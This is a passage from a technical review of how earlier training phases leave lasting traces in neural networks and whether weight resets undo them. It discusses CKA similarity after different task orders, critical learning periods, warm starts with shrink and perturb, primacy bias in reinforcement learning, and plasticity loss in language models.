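which uses the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer above it. Zero means perfect agreement according to CKA. The scores come from 2,000 test images, many more than the 64 and 128 numbers that describe each image at the two layers, so CKA's problem with small samples is not a concern here.

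Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 updates. Their mean history score at that point was 0.139 (95% confidence interval 0.127 to 0.153), and the two networks in a pair gave different answers on 3.1% of images.

| Experiment | Pairs | Mean accuracy gap (points) | History score | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite digit orders, matched checkpoints | 16 of 20 | at most 0.2 | 0.139 | 3.1% |
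| Opposite digit orders, 10,000 updates | 20 | 0.25 | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| Opposite digit orders, 50,000 updates | 5 | 0.18 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Upright and rotated digits, matched checkpoints | 5 of 5 | at most 0.2 | 0.162 | 3.2% |
| Upright and rotated digits, 10,000 updates | 5 | 0.11 | 0.165 | 2.4% |

More training didn't remove the difference. Five pairs trained for 50,000 updates, about 128 passes through the second-phase data, and their mean score rose from 0.153 to 0.190 over the last 40,000. With only five pairs, this is weak evidence that the difference grew (p = 0.060), but there is no sign that it shrank. Mutlu used no weight decay, though, so the difference might not last as long in a network trained with it.

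In the main experiment, the two halves of the first phase trained different outputs of the network, which alone might have caused the result. Mutlu therefore repeated the experiment with upright digits and digits rotated by 90 degrees, using all ten labels throughout, and found a similar score.

The two networks in a pair also contained about the same class information, though they had apparently arranged it differently. Mutlu froze them after 10,000 updates and trained new linear probes on the fully connected layer. With 500 labelled examples per class, the probes' accuracy differed by 0.09 percentage points on average, and an equivalence test put the true difference within half a point of zero.

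One possible reason for the persistence is that inactive ReLU units get no gradient. To test this, Mutlu compared ReLU with LeakyReLU, using a slightly lower learning rate because LeakyReLU had been numerically unstable at the original one. After 10,000 updates, the scores were almost the same (0.130 and 0.131). After 50,000, they were 0.155 for ReLU and 0.115 for LeakyReLU, and LeakyReLU scored lower in all five pairs.

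The statistical evidence is weak. A paired t-test gives p = 0.097 and a Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.0625, the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs. The ReLU pairs were also less well matched in behaviour, differing by 0.58 points in accuracy at that stage, compared with 0.13 for the LeakyReLU pairs. Even if the result is real, inactive units would explain only about a quarter of the score.

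### How far apart do networks with the same past end up?

Mutlu's evidence comes from one small architecture, one easy dataset and one similarity measure, but I think a missing control is a more serious limitation.

 

No pair of networks learned the tasks in the same order and differed only in their batches or in a tiny change to the initial weights. Such a pair is needed to tell how much of the 0.139 comes from the order of the tasks and how much would have appeared anyway.

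Ordinary variation between runs can be large. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 copies of a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness. Pairs with different initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images, and pairs with the same initial weights but a different data order disagreed on 10.6%. The disagreement was still 10.6% when they changed only one weight, by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows.

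The same change did not affect the predictions of a linear model, whose loss is convex. In a network with one fully connected hidden layer, it led to different predictions on 23.4% of images.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when this sensitivity occurs during training. They copied a network at different points in training, changed the copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches. At the start of training, changing one weight made the two diverge and left a barrier between them. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training led to much smaller barriers, and after half of training only a very large change, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, had a visible effect. Earlier and larger changes also made the final representations less similar. Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned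 different functions.

Frankle and colleagues had already found a similar pattern with ordinary randomness. If two copies of a ResNet-20 trained identically for the first 3% of training and then saw different batch orders, they ended with no barrier between them. A larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a dataset of about a million photographs, needed about 20%. However, Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy varied nearly as much when randomness began after 50 of 500 epochs as when it was present from the start. These results are compatible because two networks with no barrier between them can still differ on individual images. Kwok and colleagues found that the representations of such networks also differ somewhat.

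This makes Mutlu's history score harder to interpret. The second phase was identical for both networks and only their weights differed when it began, so in one sense the past certainly caused the difference. But a past that left just one weight different might also have caused a difference, and then we could not use the score to conclude anything about the effect of learning 0–4 or 5–9 first.

There is some reason to think that task order did add to the disagreement. On MNIST, Summers and Dinneen found that networks with different seeds disagreed on only 0.56% of images, and networks that differed by a one-bit change disagreed on 0.30%, compared with about 3% for Mutlu's pairs. Summers and Dinneen's networks were more accurate, which left less room for disagreement, since two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong. The maximum possible disagreement is therefore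 the sum of their error rates. Summers and Dinneen's networks reached about a third of that maximum and Mutlu's about 94%, assuming that Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images. The comparison is rough because the training methods also differed.

Small MNIST networks also seem less chaotic than larger ones. In the batch-order test by Frankle and colleagues, the only network without a barrier was the smallest, which was trained on MNIST.

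No similar comparison exists for the history score. Kornblith and colleagues found that separately initialised networks become more similar on CKA as their layers get wider, so a baseline from another architecture would not help much. They also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, develop similar early layers, so high similarity is not good evidence of a shared past.

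### Does the difference depend on what the network learned?

Chance differences between networks have no preferred direction, so chance is a poor explanation if one task order consistently leads to a different result from the other across many seeds. Mutlu's probes provide some evidence of such a difference. With only 50 labelled examples per class, the probes did better on the networks that had learned 0–4 first, by 0.50 percentage points on average over five probe seeds. They did better on those networks in 15 of 20 pairs (p = 0.011). But the effect was clear at only one of the four numbers of examples Mutlu tried, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

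The speech-recognition experiment in *Lost but not erased* is a better test because it can show whether the trace matches the content of the first phase. The models were trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another. When training returned to the first language, they relearned it 14% faster than models that had never encountered it learned it. They also had an advantage over models whose early training was in a related language. Neither a general benefit from having any first phase nor random divergence can easily explain these results.

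The order of examples can also determine what a network learns, at least if the order is consistent. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible inputs. With two different fixed orders, test accuracy reached 99.5% after 487 and 659 epochs. It was only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs when the same examples were reshuffled every epoch. The successful networks represented numbers with periodic functions, and the main frequency depended on the order of the examples, not the random seed. This shows that order can leave a specific structure in a network. However, the fixed orders continued throughout training, so the experiment did not test whether that structure would survive a shared second phase of training.

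### Two networks with the same pretrained start

If different pasts keep networks apart, a shared past might keep them together. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared image networks fine-tuned from one ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with networks trained from random weights. The second-phase data were chest X-rays or one of three sets of pictures: photographs, clip art and quick sketches. These are the CKA scores for the X-ray task, from the earliest part of the network to the latest:

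| Pair of networks | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and original pretrained | 0.623 | 0.459 | 0.290 | 0.188 | 0.045 |
| Two fine-tuned | 0.671 | 0.823 | 0.605 | 0.409 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuned and random start | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| Two random starts | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.042 |

The fine-tuned pair is far more similar at every depth, though its similarity falls towards the output. The fine-tuned networks were also closer together in weight space:

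| Second-phase data | Distance between two fine-tuned networks | Distance between two random-start networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick sketches | 219 | 777 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |

These two tables overstate the effect of pretraining because the fine-tuned networks also started from identical weights, while the random-start networks had different initial weights. Neyshabur and colleagues repeated only the barrier test with identical random weights. The barriers became slightly smaller but were still clear, whereas the fine-tuned pairs had none. So to avoid barriers, the networks needed a starting point that was both shared and already trained, which fits the finding that networks become less sensitive to small changes early in training.

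The near-zero CKA scores are surprising, since Kornblith and colleagues could match the corresponding layers of separately initialised networks 99.3% of the time. Neyshabur and colleagues used a different architecture, a ResNet without batch normalisation, but it isn't obvious that this explains such low scores. I put more weight on the large gap between the rows than on the exact scores.

 

Networks could also behave similarly despite low internal similarity. On clip art, two random-start networks shared about 87% of their mistakes, and two fine-tuned networks shared about 84%. The fine-tuned pair had fewer unshared mistakes only because it made fewer mistakes overall.

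Networks with a shared past can stay alike even when the second-phase data differ. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained network separately on photographs, clip art and sketches, then mixed the resulting weights in pairs. Performance rose near an even mix of the two networks. Mixtures of networks trained from random weights performed badly.

They also tested what the pretrained weights contribute by cutting the second-phase images into blocks and shuffling them. As the blocks got smaller, the relative accuracy advantage of fine-tuning shrank for photographs and clip art, but there was no such trend for sketches. Fine-tuning was still faster than training from random weights even when the blocks were single pixels, where shuffling leaves no recognisable shapes. Some of the benefit of pretraining therefore doesn't depend on reusing visual features.

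Whether a network keeps its pretrained representations depends on whether the new task can use them. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) pretrained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on 5,000 images. After fine-tuning with meaningful labels, including on photographs of house numbers, its representations were closer to the pretrained ones than to those of the original random weights. After fine-tuning with completely random labels, they were closer to those of the original random weights. Training on random labels had removed much of the earlier structure without any reset, presumably because it was little use for memorising arbitrary labels.

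In the image networks that Kwok and colleagues tested, longer pretraining made the outcome of fine-tuning more stable, but language models followed this pattern less reliably. The researchers fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. The final checkpoint led to the largest barriers on two of the tasks, both of which involve judging whether one text answers or implies another. They speculate that BERT may have overfitted its pretraining data and become more sensitive to small changes. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability in OLMo, a larger model that they fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

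For fine-tuned language models, they also found little or no relation between distance in weight space and barrier height. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can still end up with a barrier between them.

### When early data leave lasting marks

Research on critical learning periods provides the clearest cases of a first phase of training affecting later accuracy. The term comes from biology, where poor vision in early life can cause permanent impairment. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a cataract by blurring CIFAR-10 images. They shrank each image from 32×32 to 8×8 pixels and enlarged it again, trained on the blurred images for a varying number of epochs, and then trained on clean images for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40–60 epochs, the final network was much less accurate than the baseline and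 made up to three times as many errors.

In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, during the period of fast learning, and had little or no effect late in training. A fully connected network trained on MNIST also had a critical period, and the damage was greater in deeper networks.

The kind of deficit mattered as much as its timing. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels had no lasting effect. Replacing every image with random noise did less harm than blurring, even though noise contains no information about the images. According to Achille and colleagues, blurred images contain enough information for the network to develop features that ignore fine detail, and these features hinder later training, while noise gives the network little to learn.

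They link the timing to the Fisher information, which measures how much small changes to a network's weights affect its output. The Fisher information rises quickly at the start of training and later falls, and the network's vulnerability to blur rises and falls in a similar way. After a long blurred phase, the top layer holds most of the Fisher information, and its distribution across layers hardly changes when training switches to clean images.

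Raising the learning rate can repair most of the damage, so Achille and colleagues' claim that it is permanent regardless of how much additional training follows is too strong. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect with a ResNet-18 whose learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% each epoch. After 140 epochs of blurred images, clean training would begin at a rate of only about 0.0014. Pawlak returned the learning rate to its initial value when the clean images arrived, without resetting any weights, and almost closed the gap. Higher restart values worked better than lower ones.

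So the training schedule caused a large part of the apparent permanence. It probably didn't cause all of it, because a small gap remained, and Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, over a longer time scale.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. When Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes in the first phase, the finished network confused those classes with the ones that had always been clean, but did not confuse the clean ones with each other. Pawlak reports that this effect responds less to changes in the learning rate. The effect also depends on the content of the first phase, since one can tell from the errors which classes had corrupted images.

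Critical periods do not require non-linear units. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds them in linear networks with several layers and separate pathways for different inputs, such as those from two eyes. These periods depend mainly on depth and the structure of the data. A one-layer linear model has no critical period if the clean data determine its solution.

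Much of the effect of early training appears within a few hundred updates. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) studied this in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* using heavily pruned networks, in which most weights are fixed at zero. These networks are a sensitive test because they learn badly from poor starting weights, which a full network can often overcome. A ResNet-20 pruned to 16.8% of its weights could match the full network if it started from the weights the full network had after 500 updates, but not if it started from the initial weights.

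Shuffling those early weights within each layer removed the whole benefit, so after only 500 updates the useful part of the training history was already in the arrangement of the weights. At that point, adding random noise of up to about half the weights' initial spread did little harm. After 2,000 updates, the networks tolerated roughly twice as much.

The early changes don't depend entirely on labels. Pretraining on blurred images, or on recognising how far an image has been rotated, could produce a similarly good starting point, but took up to about 32 times as long. Pretraining on random labels for up to ten epochs was no better than starting from the initial weights, and longer pretraining on them reduced accuracy.

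## Does a reset undo the harm that earlier training can do?

Resets often restore accuracy or learning speed that a network lost through earlier training, but they don't necessarily remove what the network learned. Some effective treatments leave most of the learned structure in place and mainly change how the network responds to new data.

### Training on half the data first

Blurred images are defective data, so it is not very surprising that a first phase on them does harm. Ash and Adams found harm from a first phase with perfectly good data. They split an image dataset at random into two halves, trained a network on one half until it converged, and then trained it on all the data. A baseline network trained on all the data from fresh weights. The table gives accuracy on held-out images, in per cent, with the Adam optimiser. (SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.)

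| Data and model | After the first half | Warm start | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| SVHN, three-layer network | 67.5 | 69.4 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 31.8 | 33.3 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100, logistic regression | 9.3 | 9.9 | 10.2 |

The warm-started ResNet fitted the CIFAR-10 training images as well as the baseline did and did worse only on images it had not seen. On CIFAR-100, doubling the training data raised accuracy by 9.9 points for a network that started afresh and by 3.5 points for one that had already trained on half of the full set. Warm starting barely harmed logistic regression, a one-layer model with a convex loss, or the ResNet trained on SVHN with Adam. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the ResNet lost 1.9 points on SVHN.

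Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on half the data, saved a copy every five epochs, and started the second phase of training from each copy. Even a few epochs in the first phase were enough to reduce the final accuracy, so switching early didn't avoid the problem. The damage was greater when the first phase used a smaller fraction of the data.

They then tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate. Some warm-started networks matched the baseline, but these took about as long to train as a fresh network. Their final weights were also barely correlated with their starting weights, which suggests that they had largely forgotten the first phase. Forgetting may not be what helped, though, because a high learning rate moves the weights further and may also improve generalisation for unrelated reasons. Penalising large weights did not close the gap. At the strongest penalty in their comparison,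 the baseline reached 72.7% and the warm start 63.9%.

### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams's remedy is to shrink the weights by a factor λ and add noise before the second phase. In a simple ReLU network, shrinking alone doesn't change any classifications. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged, so multiplying a layer's weights by λ multiplies its output by λ. The next layer multiplies by λ again, and after $L$ layers every class score is $\lambda^L$ times its old value. The same class still has the highest score, but its lead is smaller and the network is less confident.

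If a three-layer network with two classes gives an image's correct class a logit 5 higher than the other's, it assigns that class a probability of 99.3%. With λ = 0.6, the lead falls to $5 \times 0.6^3 = 1.08$ and the probability to 74.7%.

This matters because, for the usual loss function, the gradient at the output is the predicted probability minus the target. Compare the old image with a new one that the network gets wrong with the same confidence:

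| | Gradient, old image | Gradient, new image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shrinking | 0.007 | 0.993 | about 148 |
| After shrinking, λ = 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | about 3 |

After a warm start, the images the network misclassifies dominate the first updates. Ash and Adams measured this imbalance between the old and new halves of CIFAR-10 and found that shrink and perturb evened it out. They think it does so without destroying what the network has learned, which would explain why the second phase is still quicker than training from scratch.

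The result holds exactly only for networks without biases or batch normalisation. In practice, a fully connected network with biases lost accuracy only when λ was below 0.6, and a ResNet with batch normalisation lost accuracy only under extreme shrinking.

Adding noise alone is a poor substitute for starting with a fresh network. In one comparison, a warm-started network reached 50.8% accuracy in 13.6 minutes, and a fresh network reached 55.2% in 34.0 minutes. Adding enough noise to bring the warm-started network up to 54.4% raised its training time to 165 minutes. Shrinking only the last layer didn't work at all.

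The choice of λ trades accuracy against training time. Ash and Adams gave a ResNet 1,000 more CIFAR-10 images at a time and trained it to convergence after each addition. With λ = 0.6, it was as accurate as a network restarted from scratch each time, and it trained much faster. Lower values made training slower but sometimes gave higher accuracy than restarting, perhaps because repeated shrinking also mildly regularises the network.

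A warm start, which keeps the old weights, often gave better results than a fresh start when the two phases used different datasets and the second dataset was small. With more second-phase data, the fresh start was frequently better. Shrink and perturb with λ = 0.3 did at least as well as the better of the two, so an engineer would not need to know in advance how much data makes a fresh start better.

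### Early experience in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards. Many agents store their past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. The earliest experience is in the buffer longest, so the agent trains on it most. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues define primacy bias as overfitting to this early experience in a way that damages later learning.

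In a deliberately extreme first experiment, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, and its network trained on them for 100,000 updates before normal training resumed. After almost a million further steps in the environment, the network had still not recovered.

In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it learned badly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with fresh weights and otherwise identical settings, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate data, and the problem was in its network.

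Their remedy is to re-draw some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals and keep the buffer. The table gives the mean of the middle half of the scores, which limits the effect of outliers. SPR played Atari games, while SAC and DrQ controlled simulated bodies, so the first row's scores can't be compared with the others.

| Algorithm | What the reset re-draws | Interval (steps) | Without resets | With resets |
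|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All layers | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

All three algorithms performed better with resets, although the 95% intervals for SAC overlap. The gain was largest at 32 updates per step, where overfitting was most likely and resets more than doubled SAC's performance. Resets still helped when the new weights came from the same random seed as the original ones, so the gain didn't come just from replacing an unlucky initialisation. Clearing the optimiser's state made almost no difference.

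In the cheetah-run task, where the ordinary agent already succeeded consistently, resets brought no major benefit and briefly lowered performance. SPR gained nothing from resets when its learning targets extended only three steps ahead. Emptying the buffer of stored experience when resetting the network was very harmful, so even SAC's full reset depended on experience from earlier training.

Higher scores don't show which problem a reset has solved. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes overfitting to early samples from plasticity loss (a reduced ability to learn from new data) and from instability, which arises because these agents train partly on their own predictions. Instability causes collapse, while the other two tend to cause gradual decline. One of the DrQ agents that Nikishin and colleagues examined had probably collapsed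 from instability. It learned nothing even though about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal, and resets fixed the problem.

In the 2026 experiments, plasticity loss was greatest very early in training. It returned after each reset, but less severely each time, and eventually became negligible. A reset therefore doesn't give lasting protection by itself, and resetting often at the beginning and rarely later might work better than resetting at fixed intervals.

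### Repeated resets during the first phase

Engineers can also reset part of a network repeatedly during the first phase, to prepare the rest for a later reset. Fine-tuning an image network usually begins with a new output layer, and *Reset It and Forget It* (Frati, Traft and colleagues, 2023) imitates this step during pretraining. Its method, called zapping, re-randomizes the weights that lead to one or more output classes and lets the network relearn them. The lower layers therefore train repeatedly with newly randomized output weights above them.

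The hardest test used Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. After pretraining, the network received a new output layer and learned 600 new characters one after another, from 15 images each, with one update per image. The best network with zapping then recognised 40.3% of test images across all 600 characters, compared with 28.5% for the best network without it.

Zapping also helped in ordinary fine-tuning with shuffled batches. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 78.4% on Omniglot and from 34.4% to 36.5% on Mini-ImageNet, a small set of natural photographs. But when the network learned the Mini-ImageNet classes one after another, adding zapping to standard pretraining helped only temporarily, and the final accuracy was similar with and without it.

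First-phase accuracy predicted these benefits poorly. In a more elaborate pretraining method that also optimised for later learning, zapping reduced accuracy on the original Mini-ImageNet classes from 45.1% to 17.1% but raised it on the new classes from 34.6% to 36.7%.

Frati, Traft and colleagues (2025), in *How Weight Resampling and Optimizers Shape the Dynamics of Continual Learning*, studied how weights change after a zap. They copied a trained network, resampled the last layer's weights in one copy, and trained both copies on the same batches. The similarity between the two last layers began near zero and rose quickly, but never exceeded 0.8 at any learning rate they tried. In networks that had been zapped before, the resampled last layer returned closer to that of the untouched copy, and the lower layers moved less.

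A reset layer can partly regain its old weights because the layers below still supply similar features. The shared training batches would also make the new weights somewhat similar to the old ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. In either case, the reset removed the layer's learned values only temporarily.

Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, applied periodic resets to the input end of a network. They pretrained a 12-layer RoBERTa language model on English text for 125,000 updates. Every 1,000 updates, they reset the token embeddings to new random values, cleared the embeddings' optimiser state and restarted their learning-rate schedule, while the rest of the model trained as usual.

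To adapt the model to a new language, the researchers froze the body and trained new embeddings on 5 million tokens of that language. Separately, they froze the English embeddings and trained the body on an English task. They then combined the new embeddings with the task-trained body. The model never saw the task in the new language before the test. XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other two tests are question answering.

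| Test | Standard pretraining | With embedding resets |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, average accuracy | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| MLQA, average F1 score | 34.3 | 43.4 |
| XQuAD, average F1 score | 36.1 | 49.0 |
| XNLI, Thai | 35.3 | 59.7 |
| XNLI, German | 62.2 | 68.5 |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 65.8 | 62.8 |
| XNLI, English | 86.1 | 85.1 |

The model with embedding resets also adapted faster. After 5,000 of the 125,000 adaptation steps, it averaged 57.8% on XNLI, while the standard model averaged 37.2%, which is close to guessing. The benefit was generally largest for languages unlike English. Resets lowered the Vietnamese score on XNLI but raised it on both question-answering tests, so Vietnamese isn't a clear exception.

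The standard model still had its knowledge after its embeddings were reset. Chen and colleagues randomly reinitialized its English embeddings and retrained them on varying amounts of English text, keeping the body frozen. With plenty of text, XNLI accuracy returned to nearly 80%. Below about 10 million tokens it dropped steeply, and with very little text it was around 35%. Because the body was the same in each case, the difference came from how well the new embeddings gave access to what it had learned. They suspect that a standard body relies on shortcuts tied to particular embeddings, and that repeated resets discourage this. That is plausible, but they don't test it separately.

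### Re-drawing only the weights that seem stuck

If earlier training leaves some weights unable to learn, resetting only those weights might be enough. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman, 2026) tried this on three image networks pretrained on ImageNet. Before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the smallest 5%, 10% or 25% of the weights, on the assumption that weights near zero contribute little and get weak gradients, and they compared four kinds of replacement value. The table lists the accuracy for ordinary fine-tuning first, then for the best selective reset.

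| Second-phase data | SimpleNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 57.9 → 60.4 (p = 0.04) | 71.7 → 72.0 (p = 0.38) | 71.6 → 71.8 (p = 0.04) |
| Brain scans | 96.1 → 95.3 (p = 0.21) | 95.1 → 95.6 (p = 0.36) | 97.7 → 98.0 (p = 0.04) |
| Fruit | 82.3 → 82.7 (p = 0.29) | 88.8 → 89.7 (p = 0.01) | 89.9 → 90.7 (p = 0.06) |

Most of the gains are below one point, and one network did worse. The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Coetzer and colleagues tried twelve settings (three proportions for each of four kinds of replacement) and tested the best one in each case against ordinary fine-tuning. The best of twelve settings will often beat a single alternative by luck. The effect on speed was larger in one case, where the ResNet-50 needed 129 epochs on textures instead of 218 (p = 0.03).

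Replacing small weights with the mean of the pretrained weights, with or without a little noise, worked best. If that mean is near zero, as it usually is, this swaps one small value for another and barely changes the network. Drawing new values from wide normal distributions, which is much closer to an ordinary reset, consistently reduced accuracy. These results therefore only weakly support the claim that re-drawing inactive weights restores the ability to learn.

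*On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning* (Zilly, Achille and colleagues, 2021) explains more precisely how weights get stuck. Suppose three weights in successive parts of a network affect the output only through their product $abc$. The gradient for $a$ is then proportional to $bc$, and likewise for the others. If all three are zero, none of them gets a gradient, however large the error. Weight decay makes this state stable because it pulls small weights back to zero faster than the tiny gradients can move them away. In a network with batch normalisation, the three weights can be a filter, the scaling factor after it, and the next layer's weights for the same channel.

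The treatment that Zilly and colleagues call a reset adjusts the existing weights rather than re-drawing them. It adds a small multiple of the identity to every filter, plus a tiny amount of noise, and raises the scaling factors. This lets the stuck weights change again and preserves everything the network learned.

| First phase → second phase | Network | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
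| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 73.1 | 74.2 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet → KMNIST (Japanese characters) | ResNet-50 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Blurred → sharp CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Blurred → sharp CIFAR-10 | All-CNN | 83.1 | 88.7 |
| Blurred → sharp CIFAR-10 | All-CNN, no trainable scaling | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| Blurred → sharp CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 87.5 | 87.3 |

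The last two networks had no mutually frozen weights, and the treatment did not help them, which fits the theory. But a ResNet-18 without trainable scaling also had none, and its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.4%, so the treatment may have other effects. Each figure is the mean of only three runs, and some of them varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points for the untreated All-CNN. In the transfer from ImageNet to pictures of clothing, accuracy rose from 97.2% to 97.8%, but the treated network also trained at a much higher learning rate.

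The treatment helped only when the second phase had enough data. With few examples, ordinary fine-tuning did better, probably because the constraints left by pretraining were useful.

### Restored plasticity or removed content?

A reset may help by removing something specific that the network learned and that interferes with the new task, or by restoring plasticity while leaving the learned content largely intact. The second explanation has considerable support, but "plasticity" covers more than one thing. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) distinguishes the ability to fit new data from the ability to generalise after fitting them, and classifies the warm-start problem as one of generalisation. Ash and Adams's warm-started networks fitted the data without trouble, and faster than fresh ones, so a general difficulty in learning cannot explain why they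 generalised worse.

Their results are hard to explain just by saying that the network learned something harmful in the first phase, either. Both halves of the data came from the same source, so nothing the network learned about CIFAR-10 in general should have conflicted with the second phase. Shrinking the weights can also help without changing the network's classifications. But the network may have memorised peculiarities of the first half and built on them. Shrinking would weaken what it memorised too, just as halving the weights reduced the trace of the first phase in the two-weight linear model.

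A reset that keeps as much of the learned structure as possible is a more direct test. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace each weight matrix $W$ before the second phase with

$$\widetilde W = W(W^\top W)^{-1/2},$$

which is the closest matrix to $W$ whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. If $W$ stretches one direction fourfold and shrinks another to a quarter, $\widetilde W$ leaves both at their original length. The learned directions survive and their relative strengths do not. This is nearly the opposite of a statistics-preserving reset, which keeps the spread of the weights and destroys their arrangement.

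The method did better than an untreated warm start and standard resets on image classification, a small GPT-style language model and reinforcement learning. Han, Park and colleagues also prove, under assumptions such as evenly spread inputs, that matrices close to this form limit how sharply the loss can curve and how unequal the units' activity can be. So a network can regain plasticity while its weights stay as near to the old ones as that constraint allows. But the networks kept training on the old data in these experiments, so the results can't show how much knowledge from the first phase would have survived without it.

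Which weights a reset re-draws can matter more than how much it destroys. An attention head has query and key weights, which determine which parts of the text it draws on, and value and output weights, which determine what information it passes on. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) compares resets of the two groups in Pythia-70M, a small language model, after long training had made it slow to form new internal mechanisms. The mechanism under study formed in all six runs when the query and key weights were re-drawn. When the value and output weights were re-drawn, it formed in none of the six, the same as with no reset. In a smaller artificial setting, re-drawing the value and output weights made learning 1.76 times slower than no reset.

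Destroying learned structure is therefore not enough to restore learning. But the query and key weights were learned too. If an established attention pattern keeps a new one from forming, re-drawing those weights restores plasticity by removing learned content, so the two explanations are not separate. The same may be true of the primacy bias, where the agent has learned a poor early solution that keeps it from learning more.

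To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter would have to check what the network still retains from the first phase after the reset, either with probes or by measuring how fast it relearns the old task. Most of these experiments measured only accuracy or reward in the second phase, and those can improve even if the network retains most of what it learned in the first.

It is also unclear how much this matters for large language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GPT-style models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell. They cleared the optimiser's state before each language, so any loss of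 plasticity had to come from the weights.

Models with 5 and 12 million parameters, not counting embeddings, became worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters began to get worse only after seven cycles, or 280 billion tokens. The larger models first improved, because knowledge of other languages helped with Vietnamese. The largest, with 314 million parameters, improved by more than 1.5% before it began to get worse. The test measures the net effect of useful knowledge and lost plasticity, so plasticity may start to fall well before a model gets worse at learning Vietnamese.

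Plasticity declined even when the mixture of languages stayed constant, so abrupt changes of language were not necessary for the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured growing weights, inactive units and attention heads that had stopped working properly, but could not identify a single cause. There is not yet a good basis for choosing which weights to reset in models like these.

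## Is the benefit of pretraining only a matter of weight size?

Weight size explains most of the benefit of a first phase of training in some experiments and almost none in others. It is a reasonable explanation to consider because a network whose starting weights have a bad scale learns slowly or unreliably, and almost any first phase might leave the weights at a better scale. If that were the only benefit, an engineer could get it by choosing random weights with a better scale.

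Researchers test this with resets that preserve some statistics of the pretrained weights. How much of the benefit of pretraining survives depends on which statistics they keep and on the task the network is trained on next.

### Scrambling a small layer

Suppose that the first phase left a layer with two inputs and four neurons, one per row:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&3\\-3&-2\\-2&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

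Every neuron gives its two inputs similar weights with the same sign, so the layer responds strongly to the sum of the inputs and only weakly to their difference. The eight weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.5.

The simplest test draws every entry afresh from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The new layer is as likely to respond to the difference as to the sum. A second test shuffles the learned values into random positions, for example

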